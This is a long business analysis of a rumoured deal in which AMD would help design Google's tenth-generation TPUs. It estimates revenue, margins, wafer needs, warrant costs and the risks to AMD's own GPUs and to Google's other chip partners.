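The tenth generation of TPUs is likely to arrive in 2028, and Broadcom is very probably working on at least one of its chips, because Tan said the company was already developing TPUs for 2028 and 2029. It is less likely that Broadcom will instead be supplying large numbers of ninth-generation chips in 2028, because Tan spoke of successive generations, though customers do keep buying a TPU after its successor comes out.

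Google probably has room for more than one partner. Ibarra and colleagues refer to "various" v9 and v10 chips, which suggests several versions of each generation, but do not name the companies designing them. Marvell has not said which TPU generations its products will accompany, and nothing comparable to Triggerfish has emerged for MediaTek in the tenth generation.

### Whose work AMD would take

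If AMD became the full design partner for a TPU that combines CPU cores with an accelerator, MediaTek would be the most likely to lose work, because it would otherwise be the natural choice to design a successor to Triggerfish. If AMD got a standard training or inference chip, either Broadcom or MediaTek could lose it. By Tan's account of the eighth generation, MediaTek would have the training chip and Broadcom the inference chip, but Google can reassign the work with each generation.

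Google could also give AMD an additional chip that no other partner was going to design. No partner would lose a contract, but Broadcom and MediaTek might still sell fewer TPUs. A customer that needs 100,000 accelerators for reinforcement learning will buy fewer of Broadcom's if it buys some of AMD's. While TSMC's capacity remains scarce, wafers used for AMD's TPU will also be unavailable for the other partners' chips.

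In either case, Broadcom would probably keep its networking business, since Google has to connect the racks no matter who designs the TPU. Marvell would also keep most of its work, because storage, network and memory controllers can serve any TPU. However, Marvell's inference accelerators could compete with AMD's chip for the same workloads.

If AMD supplied only a CPU chiplet, it might take that work from MediaTek or from Google's own Axion team, which uses Arm's designs. Broadcom might lose nothing, and if it were the chip's design partner, it would have the extra job of fitting AMD's chiplet into the package.

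If AMD also supplied the base chiplet under Google's matrix units, with the memory controllers and chip-to-chip links that the MI300A has there, Broadcom would lose some of its most valuable work on that TPU, even if it still handled the final package. Broadcom counts both memory controllers and chip-to-chip links among its main strengths.

If AMD licensed IP to Google, it would mainly displace Arm, whose CPU cores Google would otherwise use. Broadcom's and MediaTek's revenue would change little, and Marvell's products would be unaffected.

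## What a TPU contract could add to AMD's sales and profit

A TPU contract could bring AMD less than $100 million a year or more than $10 billion, depending on AMD's role and the number of chips Google orders. Neither company has confirmed that a contract exists, so its terms are unknown. But AMD's results and forecasts can be used to estimate how much each kind of contract would matter relative to AMD's size.

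### AMD's revenue in 2026 and 2027

AMD's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion, up 45% from a year earlier (Blackwood, 2026). The data-centre segment, which sells EPYC processors and Instinct GPUs, nearly doubled its sales to $8.5 billion. AMD expects revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter. That would be more than Intel's for the first time (Dina, 2026).

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts on a call that in 2027 "the overall company will grow greater than 80 percent". Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the call, gives the same figure and adds that AMD expects server CPU sales to double and data centres to bring in more than 80% of revenue.

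| Period | AMD's revenue |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $10.3 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.5 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | About $17 billion |
| Full year 2026 (sum of the above) | About $52 billion |
| Full year 2027 (at 80% growth) | About $94 billion |

The 2027 figure is a low estimate if AMD meets its forecast, because Su said "greater than". AMD could miss the forecast, which depends on roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems that customers plan to install in 2027. An analyst asked whether those customers would have the land and financing. Su replied that AMD had planned the work with them and knew which data centres the GPUs would go to, Kovar reported.

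AMD's existing custom work is small by comparison. In its second-quarter report, AMD (2026) put custom products and development services at about 4% of revenue in the first half of the year, or roughly $870 million. A year earlier they made up 11%, or about $1.7 billion. Most of this revenue presumably comes from console chips.

### Revenue from one million TPUs

AMD's yearly revenue from the project would be the number of TPU packages shipped multiplied by its revenue per package. Suppose Google orders one million packages a year. AMD's revenue would be $1.5 billion if it supplied $1,500 of CPU chiplets for each package, or $10 billion if it sold Google the finished chips for $10,000 each. The volume and prices here are illustrative.

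| Packages a year | CPU chiplets at $1,500 | Share of 2027 base | Finished chips at $10,000 | Share of 2027 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.15 billion | 0.2% | $1 billion | 1.1% |
| 1 million | $1.5 billion | 1.6% | $10 billion | 10.6% |
| 3 million | $4.5 billion | 4.8% | $30 billion | 32% |

A contract for a million sets of CPU chiplets would add $1.5 billion to AMD's sales. That would nearly double its custom business at the 2026 pace, but barely change the company's total sales. AMD's own GPUs bring in at least $10 billion per gigawatt, so AMD could get the same revenue by selling 0.15 gigawatts of them or less.

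Broadcom's sales can help check the price of a finished chip. Broadcom takes in $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt of TPUs, or $11,000 to $12,000 per kilowatt. If one TPU needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the host CPU, network and cooling, Broadcom's revenue per TPU is about $17,000. The 1.5 kilowatts is an assumption, and the revenue may include networking parts, but $10,000 could well be too low for a main TPU. At $17,000 each, a million packages would add $17 billion to AMD's sales, or 18% of the 2027 base.

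Under the same assumption, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i chips for 2027 would be about 3.3 million chips, so one million a year is realistic for a standard training or inference TPU. That volume may be far too high for a special version for reinforcement learning, the kind of chip that SemiAnalysis's remark about CPU cores suggests, and 100,000 packages might be closer.

The $1,500 for CPU chiplets is harder to check, because AMD sells complete processors and a chiplet has no list price. It would cover, for example, two chiplets at $750 each. If Google wanted only one, to run the host's routine tasks, AMD's revenue from CPU chiplets would be half as much.

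If AMD instead sold an **IP licence** with a 5% royalty on the same $1,500 of CPU technology, it would earn $75 per package, or $75 million a year on a million packages, plus a one-off fee. The royalties would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 base. AMD tells investors that it may sell or license parts of its IP from time to time, so such a deal would fit its existing policy.

### From revenue to gross profit

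AMD's adjusted gross margin was 56% in the third quarter, and the company forecast about 55% for the fourth. The third-quarter margin was 54% after including costs that adjusted figures usually exclude, such as those from past acquisitions. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, told analysts in August that data-centre AI chips had slightly lower margins than the company average, according to StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In the same exchange, Hu indicated that server CPUs had higher margins.

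Design partners can earn higher margins than AMD. Broadcom's semiconductor business earns a margin of about 67%, though probably less on TPUs. As a newcomer, AMD might have to charge less than Broadcom to win the contract and buy some design blocks from other companies.

The next table assumes gross margins of 40% on a finished TPU, 50% on CPU chiplets and 95% on a licence. The base is $94 billion of revenue at a 55% gross margin, or about $51.7 billion of gross profit.

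| Contract, for one million packages a year | Revenue | Assumed margin | Gross profit | AMD's overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No TPU contract | None | None | None | 55.0% |
| Finished chips | $10 billion | 40% | $4 billion | 53.6% |
| CPU chiplets | $1.5 billion | 50% | $0.75 billion | 54.9% |
| IP licence | $0.075 billion | 95% | $0.07 billion | 55.0% |

Making finished chips would add by far the most profit, but it would also lower AMD's margin by 1.4 percentage points. AMD's margin is an average across its businesses, so even a profitable business lowers it if that business's own margin is below 55%.

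Much of the difference could come from memory resold at cost. If memory makes up $4,000 of the $10,000 price, AMD's gross profit of $4,000 on each package is a margin of 40%. If Google bought the memory itself, AMD would charge $6,000 and make the same $4,000, a margin of 67%. AMD's revenue from a million packages would fall from $10 billion to $6 billion, but its profit would not change. Margins on custom chips are therefore hard to compare between companies without knowing who buys the memory.

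Investors watch AMD's gross margin. AMD's shares fell after its August results, and Morningstar's *3 reasons AMD's stock is falling* listed gross margin among the causes. J.P. Morgan's Harlan Sur wrote that the 56% margin forecast was modestly below what big investors had expected. Investors could react similarly to a contract to make finished TPUs, at least until the extra profit appeared in the results.

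Gross profit also excludes engineering costs. If a full TPU design cost $500 million and Google paid half in fees, AMD would have to recover the other $250 million. In the finished-chip scenario, that would take about three weeks of gross profit at a million packages a year, but more than seven months at 100,000.

### When the revenue could begin

At Google's recent pace of one TPU generation a year, the tenth would arrive around April 2028. It would arrive in the first half of 2029 if Google returned to its average since 2015 of about 1.6 years per generation.

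Sales of finished chips usually start some months after the announcement. Google announced the eighth-generation TPU in April 2026, and Broadcom had begun production shipments of the TPU 8i by early September. A similar gap would put AMD's first substantial revenue in the second half of 2028 and its first full year in 2029. A supplier of CPU chiplets would be paid slightly earlier, because the chiplets are needed before the package can be assembled.

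AMD's forecast for 2027 is therefore very unlikely to include sales of tenth-generation chips. AMD may also be much larger by the time they arrive. Su told analysts in August that the market for AI and high-performance computing would grow by about 40% a year to nearly $2 trillion in 2030, and that AMD would grow faster. If AMD's revenue grew by 40% a year after 2027, it would reach about $131 billion in 2028 and $184 billion in 2029. The $10 billion from finished chips would be 5.4% of revenue in 2029, and the $1.5 billion from chiplets would be 0.8%.

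AMD reports revenue from development services as the work proceeds, so engineering fees for a 2028 chip could appear in its results in 2026 and 2027. The fees would be hard to spot in quarterly revenue of more than $13 billion.

AMD probably had not signed a TPU contract with several hundred million dollars of guaranteed fees by 27 June 2026. According to its second-quarter report, AMD had $222 million of revenue still to earn on that date under contracts that originally ran for more than a year. That total covers development work, IP licences and products for all its customers, and such a TPU contract would have made it larger.

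That is only weak evidence against the August rumour, because Google could have signed later or agreed to pay in stages that it can cancel. The $222 million figure also excludes some firm business, since Meta had already made a binding commitment to buy a first gigawatt of AMD's GPUs, which is worth far more.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

All these scenarios treat TPU revenue as an addition to AMD's other sales, which is right only if AMD can get enough parts for both. Eastmoney reported that AMD's management said demand exceeded supply. The article named wafers, substrates, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as limits on growth. According to ABI Research's *AMD expands partnership with Meta on 6 GW*, Su had already warned in February that tight supply could affect the timing of Meta's order.

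The shortage seems to affect AMD's ability to exceed its plans more than its ability to meet them. In August, Su said AMD had more than enough supply to meet its forecasts. By November AMD had secured more, which was one reason it raised its forecast for 2027 server CPU growth from over 70% to about 100%.

CPU chiplets would use few wafers. An eight-core AMD chiplet measured about 81 square millimetres in 2022, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 800 of that size. If 90% of them worked, AMD would need about 2,800 wafers to make two million chiplets, enough for a million TPUs.

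If each main compute chiplet measured 800 square millimetres, a wafer would hold about 65, of which perhaps 45 would work. A million TPUs with two compute chiplets each would then take about 44,000 wafers, 16 times as many as the CPU chiplets. With the margins assumed above, AMD would earn about $270,000 of gross profit per wafer on CPU chiplets and about $90,000 on finished TPUs.

When wafers are scarce, profit per wafer matters more to AMD than total revenue, which makes the chiplet contract more attractive than its revenue alone would. AMD would still have to compare the contract's profit per wafer with that of its own processors. Suppose an EPYC processor with eight such chiplets sells for $10,000, or $1,250 per chiplet, while Google pays $750 per chiplet. The EPYC also needs an I/O chiplet and a larger package, but if AMD could sell every EPYC it made, supplying Google at that price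 might reduce its profit.

Packaging may be a tighter limit for finished TPUs. If each AMD GPU uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's power, the 3 gigawatts planned for 2027 amount to about 1.5 million GPUs. A million finished TPUs would increase the number of advanced packages needed by up to two thirds, and each TPU would also need several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America estimated that AMD's Helios rack already has almost 50% more of this memory than the competition and asked whether that exposed AMD to rising memory prices.

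AMD would also have to pay for parts before Google paid for the chips. If AMD supplied a million TPUs a year at a cost of $6,000 each, three months of stock would tie up $1.5 billion. AMD's inventory had already grown from $8.5 billion in June to $11.5 billion in September, and its free cash flow fell by almost two thirds in the third quarter, according to Dina. AMD could afford the stock, but Google might have to pay part of the cost in advance.

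Supply could be much less of a constraint in 2028, because TSMC will have had time to add capacity and AMD can reserve some of it for a chip it knows is coming. At the end of June AMD had $30.3 billion of firm commitments for wafers, substrates, cloud computing and other purchases, but only $2.9 billion of that fell due in 2028, so it had ordered little of what it would need that year, with or without a TPU. Google could also let AMD use wafers or packaging that Google had reserved. Supply would hardly matter under an IP licence, because AMD would not order the silicon.

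### The warrants AMD gave OpenAI and Meta

AMD has twice used its own shares to win a very large customer. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million new shares at one cent each, and in February 2026 it gave Meta another on similar terms. If a customer earned all its shares, it would pay AMD $1.6 million for them. They would be worth about $75 billion at the 2 November 2026 closing price of $466.84 (EconoTimes, *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry*, 2026).

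OpenAI and Meta have to buy GPUs to earn the shares. Meta's first tranche vests when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt, and the rest vests as Meta's purchases grow to 6 gigawatts, Hu said on a February call (AMD transcript, 2026). AMD's share price also has to reach certain targets, and each tranche has further technical and commercial conditions. Neither customer had earned any shares by 27 June 2026. OpenAI can exercise its warrant until October 2030 and Meta until February 2031.

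AMD had about 1.63 billion shares in June. If both customers earned everything, they would own about 16% of the enlarged company between them.

The discount grows with the share price, as with Marvell's warrant. Arya suggested that AMD earns at least $15 billion per gigawatt, and Su confirmed only that the figure was in the double-digit billions. At $15 billion, 6 gigawatts would bring in $90 billion. AMD bought back shares at an average of about $200 in the first half of 2026. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $32 billion, a discount of 36%. At $467, the discount would be 83%.

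Existing shareholders are better off in the second case, despite the larger discount, because a rise from $200 to $467 adds about $435 billion to the value of their shares. Under the price targets, customers collect the most expensive tranches only after such gains. But the warrants make AMD's profits harder to interpret. In the third quarter AMD recorded a change of $1.1 billion in the value of its customer warrants. Its operating profit rose 42% from the previous quarter, while its net profit rose only 6%. Blackwood advised analysts to look at the adjusted figures as well.

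Google might ask AMD for a similar warrant, since Marvell gave it one in August 2026. Suppose Google bought $1.5 billion of CPU chiplets a year for three years, or $4.5 billion in total. It would earn the right to buy 8 million AMD shares if the warrant were proportional to those for the $90 billion from OpenAI or Meta. The table shows the cost to AMD's shareholders if Google paid one cent a share and if it paid the November market price of $467.

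| AMD's share price when Google uses the warrant | Cost at one cent a share | Share of Google's spending | Cost at $467 a share | Share of Google's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $1.6 billion | 36% | None | 0% |
| $467 | $3.7 billion | 83% | None | 0% |
| $700 | $5.6 billion | 124% | $1.9 billion | 41% |

At a 50% margin, AMD would make $2.25 billion of gross profit on the chiplets. With shares at $467, a one-cent warrant on this scale would cost AMD $1.5 billion more than that profit, so AMD would have no reason to offer it. A 5% discount would require giving Google only about 480,000 shares at the same share price.

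AMD also has less to gain from such a gift than it did with OpenAI and Meta. Those agreements brought orders for its own Instinct GPUs and showed other buyers that two of the largest AI companies would rely on them. A chiplet contract would do little to promote Instinct. If AMD hoped to become a full design partner for several generations of TPUs, the possible sales would be far larger, and a warrant with an exercise price near the market price would be easier to justify.

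## Whether TPU work would help or hurt AMD's own GPUs

AMD would earn money from a TPU contract, but it could also lose sales of its own GPUs, because Google now supplies TPUs to companies that buy AMD's Instinct chips. The size of that loss depends on whether AMD's work makes the TPU noticeably better and whether the TPU's buyers would otherwise have chosen AMD. Google also has reason to worry, since it would be showing its plans to a competitor.

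### What AMD has said about custom chips

In December 2025, eight months before the rumour, AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, told investors that custom chips would take 20% to 25% of a $1 trillion data-centre market (AMD transcript, *Barclays Annual Global Technology Conference*, 2025). Hu said Google and Broadcom had done very good work on the TPU, but called TPUs "very specific" in the workloads they support. She expected general-purpose GPUs to keep most of the market because customers want flexibility.

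AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, gave the same range that month at *UBS's 2025 Global Technology and AI Conference* (2025). She argued that the designers of a custom chip must decide in advance what to build into it, while AI developers keep changing their algorithms. A programmable GPU can adapt to those changes.

This argument is stronger against custom chips in general than against the TPU. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Matt Ramsay, AMD's head of investor relations, called Gemini 3 "an incredibly good model" at the Barclays event. Google also has nearly 100 TPU customers. AMD sells GPUs, so it has an interest in describing TPUs as narrow.

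Ramsay also said the market did not have to go entirely to GPUs or entirely to custom chips, and saw "semi-custom opportunities in between". His example was the MI430, for which AMD replaced the main compute chiplet of its MI450 design with one better suited to scientific computing. Meta's version of the MI450 is also semi-custom. In August 2026, according to StatementDog's transcript, Su said AMD could make a smaller change by adjusting the amount of memory for customers whose models need less.

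At the UBS event, the analyst Timothy Arcuri asked Su whether AMD would build an ASIC for a customer. Su said she did not call AMD's semi-custom work an ASIC business, because an ASIC business designs any chip a customer asks for, and that was "not necessarily where we shine". She said AMD did best when it combined its own IP with the customer's. Earlier in the interview, she had listed "the possibility of doing ASICs" among AMD's capabilities, so she did not rule them out. But her answer fits the TPU rumour much better if AMD is supplying CPU cores for the chip than if it is laying out the whole chip for Google.

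### How big the custom market could be

In 2026 AMD's executives kept to the same general view but gave less exact answers. Su said in May that GPUs would still be the "vast majority" of the market as the primary accelerator (AMD, 2026). In June Hu listed ASICs among the chips for which demand was rising, but neither she nor Ramsay gave a market share (transcript in AMD, 2026). The slides for AMD's July event divide the accelerator market into training and inference, not into GPUs and custom chips (AMD, 2026). Su repeated the July totals on the August earnings call, again without separating GPUs from custom chips (AllMind, *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call*, 2026).

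The totals themselves rose a great deal. The table applies the December percentages to each of them.

| AMD's estimate for 2030 | What it includes | Total | 20% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, data centre | Accelerators, server CPUs and the networking that joins accelerators | Over $1 trillion | Over $200–250 billion |
| July 2026, accelerators only | GPUs and, presumably, custom chips | $1.4 trillion | $280–350 billion |
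| July 2026, accelerators and server CPUs | The row above plus $220 billion of CPUs | $1.62 trillion | $324–405 billion |
| July 2026, all computing | Also PC and embedded chips | About $2 trillion | $400–500 billion |

The accelerator row is the best guide because the percentages only make sense as shares of accelerators. Ramsay said GPUs would make up the other 75% to 80%, which leaves nothing for CPUs or networking. The $2 trillion total is a poor base because it includes chips for laptops and factory equipment. All of these totals cover silicon that AMD sells or could sell. Hu said AMD leaves out racks, cables and buildings, which is one reason Nvidia's market estimates are larger.

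Broadcom's forecasts suggest that a custom share of 25% may be too low. AMD's slides show the accelerator market growing from about $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030. At a steady growth rate, it would reach about $640 billion in 2028. Broadcom expects about $230 billion of AI revenue in its fiscal 2028. If custom accelerators remain 73% of that, Broadcom will sell about $168 billion of them, or 26% of the market, not counting sales by MediaTek, Marvell or Amazon's suppliers. Broadcom could miss its forecast, or the market could grow faster than AMD expects, but a custom share of 20% is hard to reconcile with the two companies' numbers.

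AMD's long-range forecasts also change quickly. Its estimate of the server CPU market in 2030 went from about $60 billion in November 2025 to over $120 billion in May 2026 and $220 billion in July.

### Customers who buy from both

In July 2026, Burke counted 14 gigawatts of commitments to AMD's AI systems, with up to 6 each from OpenAI and Meta and up to 2 from Anthropic (Burke (2026), in *AMD Advancing AI 2026*). The firm orders are smaller. Hu told the Barclays audience that OpenAI had committed to the first gigawatt, and Meta's firm commitment is also for one gigawatt.

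All three companies have bought, rented or tested TPUs:

- **Anthropic** is the clearest case. Its agreement with AMD, for MI455X GPUs in Helios racks, is less than half the size of its 5-gigawatt TPU order for 2027, even if Anthropic takes the full 2 gigawatts.
- **Meta** agreed to rent TPUs from Google in a deal worth billions of dollars, The Information reported in February 2026. That was the same month as Meta's agreement with AMD.
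- **OpenAI** has the weakest link. Reuters reported in June 2025 that it had begun renting TPUs through Google Cloud, but OpenAI said it was only testing them and had no plans to use them on a large scale.

AMD says Microsoft and Oracle are also adopting Helios. Both compete with Google Cloud, which gives them a reason to avoid depending on TPUs.

Because of this overlap, TPUs compete with Instinct for the same budgets. A customer that can run its models on both will buy more of whichever chip produces more tokens per dollar. AMD claimed in July that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which it called its leading competitor. It gave no such figure for TPUs, although they are at least as important an alternative for Anthropic.

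### How many lost GPU sales would cancel the gain

AMD earns much more from its own GPUs than it would from parts of a TPU, so losing a relatively small number of GPU sales could leave it worse off. One million TPUs would need about 1.5 gigawatts, at the 1.5 kilowatts each assumed earlier. One analyst suggested that AMD earns $15 billion in revenue per gigawatt of its own systems. At that rate and an assumed gross margin of 50%, each gigawatt of lost sales would cost AMD $7.5 billion in gross profit.

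| AMD's role on one million TPUs | Gross profit from Google | Lost GPU sales that would cancel it | Share of the TPUs' 1.5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | $4 billion | 0.53 gigawatts | 36% |
| CPU chiplets | $0.75 billion | 0.10 gigawatts | 7% |
| IP licence | $0.07 billion | 0.01 gigawatts | 0.6% |

AMD would lose money overall on a chiplet contract if its involvement led customers to choose TPUs over Instinct GPUs for just 0.1 gigawatts of computing capacity. Anthropic's agreement with AMD is up to 20 times that size.

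However, only the sales that AMD loses because of its own involvement count against the contract. If Anthropic would have bought the TPUs anyway, AMD loses nothing by supplying chiplets for them. Google also keeps many TPUs for its own models. AMD did not name Google among the buyers of Helios, so it probably has few Instinct sales to lose there. If Google kept half of the million TPUs, AMD's involvement would have to cause about 13% of the rest to replace AMD GPUs before the chiplet contract lost money.

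Shortages reduce the risk further. Hu said in December that customers' main constraint was a lack of computing infrastructure, and Su said in August that they still wanted much more. When a company buys every accelerator it can get, one more TPU rarely replaces an AMD GPU. Nobody knows whether chips will still be scarce in 2028, when a tenth-generation TPU might arrive. If they are plentiful by then, AMD's GPUs will compete with TPUs much more directly.

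### Engineers

Arcuri raised a related concern with Su at the UBS event. He said AMD was competing with Intel, Nvidia and custom chips at once and was still not a very large company. Su replied that AMD's 25,000 engineers develop technology shared across all its products, and called this a strength.

Designing a CPU chiplet for Google's TPUs could help AMD's own GPUs. AMD already has to design Zen cores for its servers, and its engineers could use what they learn about connecting those cores to an accelerator in later Instinct systems.

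The argument that TPU work would help AMD's own GPUs is less convincing for a full TPU. AMD could not reuse Google's matrix units in an Instinct GPU. The software would not carry over either, because TPUs rely on Google's own compiler, while developers program AMD's GPUs through a separate system called ROCm. Almost none of the work would benefit AMD's other customers, unlike its work on Meta's GPU. A TPU project would also take experienced engineers away from the MI600, due in 2028.

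### Would Google build it without AMD?

The simplest reply to these objections is that Google will make a tenth-generation TPU whatever AMD decides. If AMD refused, Google could turn to MediaTek, Arm or Intel for the CPU cores. AMD's GPUs would then face nearly the same competitor, and AMD would earn nothing from it.

Working on the TPU would do the least harm to AMD's Instinct GPUs if AMD were easy to replace, but AMD could also charge the least in that case. If MediaTek could supply an equally good CPU chiplet, AMD's involvement would not hurt Instinct, but Google would have little reason to pay a high price. If AMD's experience with stacking made the TPU 10% faster, AMD could charge more, but Instinct would have to compete with that faster TPU. AMD would do best to supply a part that Google values for something other than Instinct's main selling points, such as compatibility with x86 software.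 This would make it more convenient for customers to run their existing programs on a TPU, but would not necessarily make the TPU better at producing tokens.

Custom-chip work would also replace some of the revenue AMD lost if customers moved away from GPUs. Suppose custom chips took 40% of the $1.4 trillion accelerator market in 2030 instead of 25%. GPU sales would be $210 billion lower, and if AMD had a tenth of them, it would lose $21 billion of revenue. Selling a million sets of CPU chiplets would replace $1.5 billion of that, or 7%. Selling a million finished TPUs at $10,000 each would replace almost half. A chiplet contract is therefore too small to protect AMD against a large shift towards custom chips, though the experience could help AMD win bigger contracts.

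### AMD already sells CPUs for rival systems

AMD already sells EPYC processors as hosts for competitors' accelerators, including the TPU 8tx and OpenAI's first custom chip. In June, Ramsay told investors that companies launching custom accelerators mainly wanted to know which CPU would get the most out of an expensive chip, and that AMD took part in nearly every tender for servers using these accelerators.

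AMD advertises how well its CPUs work with Nvidia's GPUs. An endnote to the July slides describes a test in which an EPYC processor held part of a model's weights in memory and sent them to an Nvidia B200. The PCIe link between them ran at 89% to 95% of its maximum speed, so the link was limiting the output. AMD calculated that the faster link in its newest CPU would make the B200 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast at this task.

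AMD's CPU business is large enough to justify selling CPUs to makers of rival accelerators. AMD had 46% of server CPU revenue in early 2026, and Su is aiming for more than half of a market that AMD expects to reach $220 billion. If AMD refused to sell to these customers, it would lose those sales to Intel or Arm and do little to help Instinct.

But an EPYC processor is a standard product that AMD can sell to Google, OpenAI and its own Helios customers without giving any of them a special advantage. A CPU chiplet fitted to a TPU would help only Google's chip. AMD's current EPYC sales are strong evidence that it is willing to supply rivals, but weaker evidence that it would help design a rival's package.

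AMD has come closer to that with Cerebras, which makes AI chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. In July the two companies announced a combined system for very fast inference. The slides describe splitting each request into two stages, because reading the prompt mainly needs computing power and writing the answer mainly needs memory bandwidth. AMD claims that adding Cerebras's chips to Helios can deliver up to five times as many tokens per kilowatt. AMD's position has changed since December, when Ramsay said the company was not yet convinced that the balance between the two stages was settled enough to justify dedicated hardware.

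Customers for the combined system in the Cerebras partnership also buy AMD's Instinct GPUs, whereas a TPU with an AMD chiplet would bring no Instinct sales.

### What AMD would learn about future TPUs

Google would have to tell AMD about a chip perhaps two years before announcing it. How much AMD learned would depend on its role. The table shows what each arrangement would normally require.

| AMD's role | What AMD would need to know | What Google could keep to itself |
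|---|---|---|
| IP licensor | The manufacturing process and the speed and power targets for the CPU cores | Almost everything about the TPU |
| Chiplet supplier | The connection to the other chiplets, the limits on power and heat, the schedule and the number of packages | The matrix units, the network and the compiler |
| Full design partner | The complete logic design, the memory, the network links, the volume and the cost | The compiler and later generations |

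Even a chiplet supplier would learn commercially useful facts. If Google asked for two million sets of chiplets for delivery in early 2028, AMD could estimate how many TPUs Google planned to make and when they would reach customers. AMD's sales team could use that information in negotiations with Anthropic, for example by offering a discount just before the new TPU appeared.

Customers usually protect confidential information with a contract that lets the supplier use it only for their project. The supplier can also assign a separate team, keep the files on systems that other employees cannot open, and bar the team's engineers from working on competing chips for a fixed period. Google could also limit what it gave AMD. If Broadcom or MediaTek assembled the package, AMD might need only a specification of the connection and a simulation model that behaves like the TPU without revealing its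 design.

These measures work less well for senior managers, because whoever at AMD decides how to divide TSMC's wafers between the TPU and Instinct needs the forecasts for both. Google would also struggle to prove where an idea came from if AMD later released a GPU with a feature resembling one in the TPU.

The information would also lose value with time. AMD has probably settled the main features of the MI600 already, so details of a TPU due in the same year would come too late to change it much. They could influence AMD's next GPU after the MI600, but by then Google would have announced the TPU and described much of its design at technical conferences, as it did with the eighth generation.

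OpenAI has already accepted a similar risk. Ramsay said that its executives and engineers met weekly with AMD's for 18 to 24 months before the companies announced their agreement, and that OpenAI influenced the GPU's design. During the same period, OpenAI was preparing its own chip with Broadcom. But OpenAI had a strong reason to be open, because the meetings improved a product it planned to buy in huge quantities. The TPU part is the only product Google would be helping AMD build that Google is known to want.

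AMD's other customers might also object. OpenAI and Meta, which compete with Google in AI models, have told AMD a great deal about how their models run, and they would want to be sure that none of this reached Google through a joint project. AMD would also have to give Google details of future Zen cores, even though Google designs a competing CPU, Axion. That gives each company some protection, because both would suffer if either misused what it learned.

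### Broadcom, Nvidia and Intel

Broadcom avoids the most direct conflict because it sells no GPUs. It gains when a customer chooses a TPU over an Instinct or Nvidia system, and it has no GPU sales to lose. It still has to keep each customer's designs confidential from the others, but it has no accelerator of its own that could benefit from them. If AMD and Broadcom offered Google the same service at the same price, Google would have good reason to choose Broadcom.

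Nvidia works in a limited way with companies that design their own accelerators. In May 2025 it launched NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets customers design their own processors and add the circuits to connect them through NVLink, the fast link between Nvidia's GPUs. Google's partners MediaTek and Marvell were among the first to offer design help under the programme.

Amazon is the most important known customer for NVLink Fusion. At the Barclays event, the moderator told AMD's executives that at least some versions of Amazon's planned Trainium4 accelerator would use it. Amazon was willing to use an Nvidia link even though its own chips compete with Nvidia's. It did not have to let Nvidia design the accelerator or see its most valuable parts, because a link needs only a well-defined connection at the edge of the chip.

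AMD takes a more open approach to links. Ramsay said AMD had licensed the technology behind Infinity Fabric to the group that develops UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators, and that customers could choose how to carry the traffic. This could make Google less worried about depending on AMD, but it would not ease the worry about secrecy, which has more to do with AMD's GPU business than with who controls the link.

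Intel's position is closer to AMD's because it also sells x86 CPUs and develops its own AI accelerators. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, set up a group in 2025 to expand its custom-chip work. Intel told investors in January 2026 that this business had reached annual sales of more than $1 billion. Broadcom earns about 12 times that amount from custom accelerators in a single quarter.

In 2022 Intel and Google introduced a chip they had designed together to handle networking and storage in Google's servers. It took that work off the server's CPU and did not compete with Intel's main products, so both companies had little to fear from sharing their plans.

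Intel's September 2025 agreement with Nvidia is a closer parallel to what AMD might do for Google. Intel said it would build x86 server CPUs to Nvidia's requirements, and PC chips that combine Intel's CPU cores with Nvidia's graphics chiplets in one package. Intel also sells graphics chips, so the agreement shows that a maker of x86 CPUs can find it worthwhile to put a competitor's processor beside its own cores. But Intel was much weaker in graphics than AMD is in AI accelerators, so it risked fewer sales.

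By late 2026, large companies were known to have made deals with Nvidia and Intel to buy links, CPU cores and supporting chips from a competitor. Neither Nvidia nor Intel is publicly known to have taken a hyperscaler's main AI accelerator from architecture to production. A Google deal for AMD's CPU cores would be fairly similar to these deals. Having AMD develop a complete TPU would require much more trust, and Google already has two partners for that work that do not sell a rival to the TPU.
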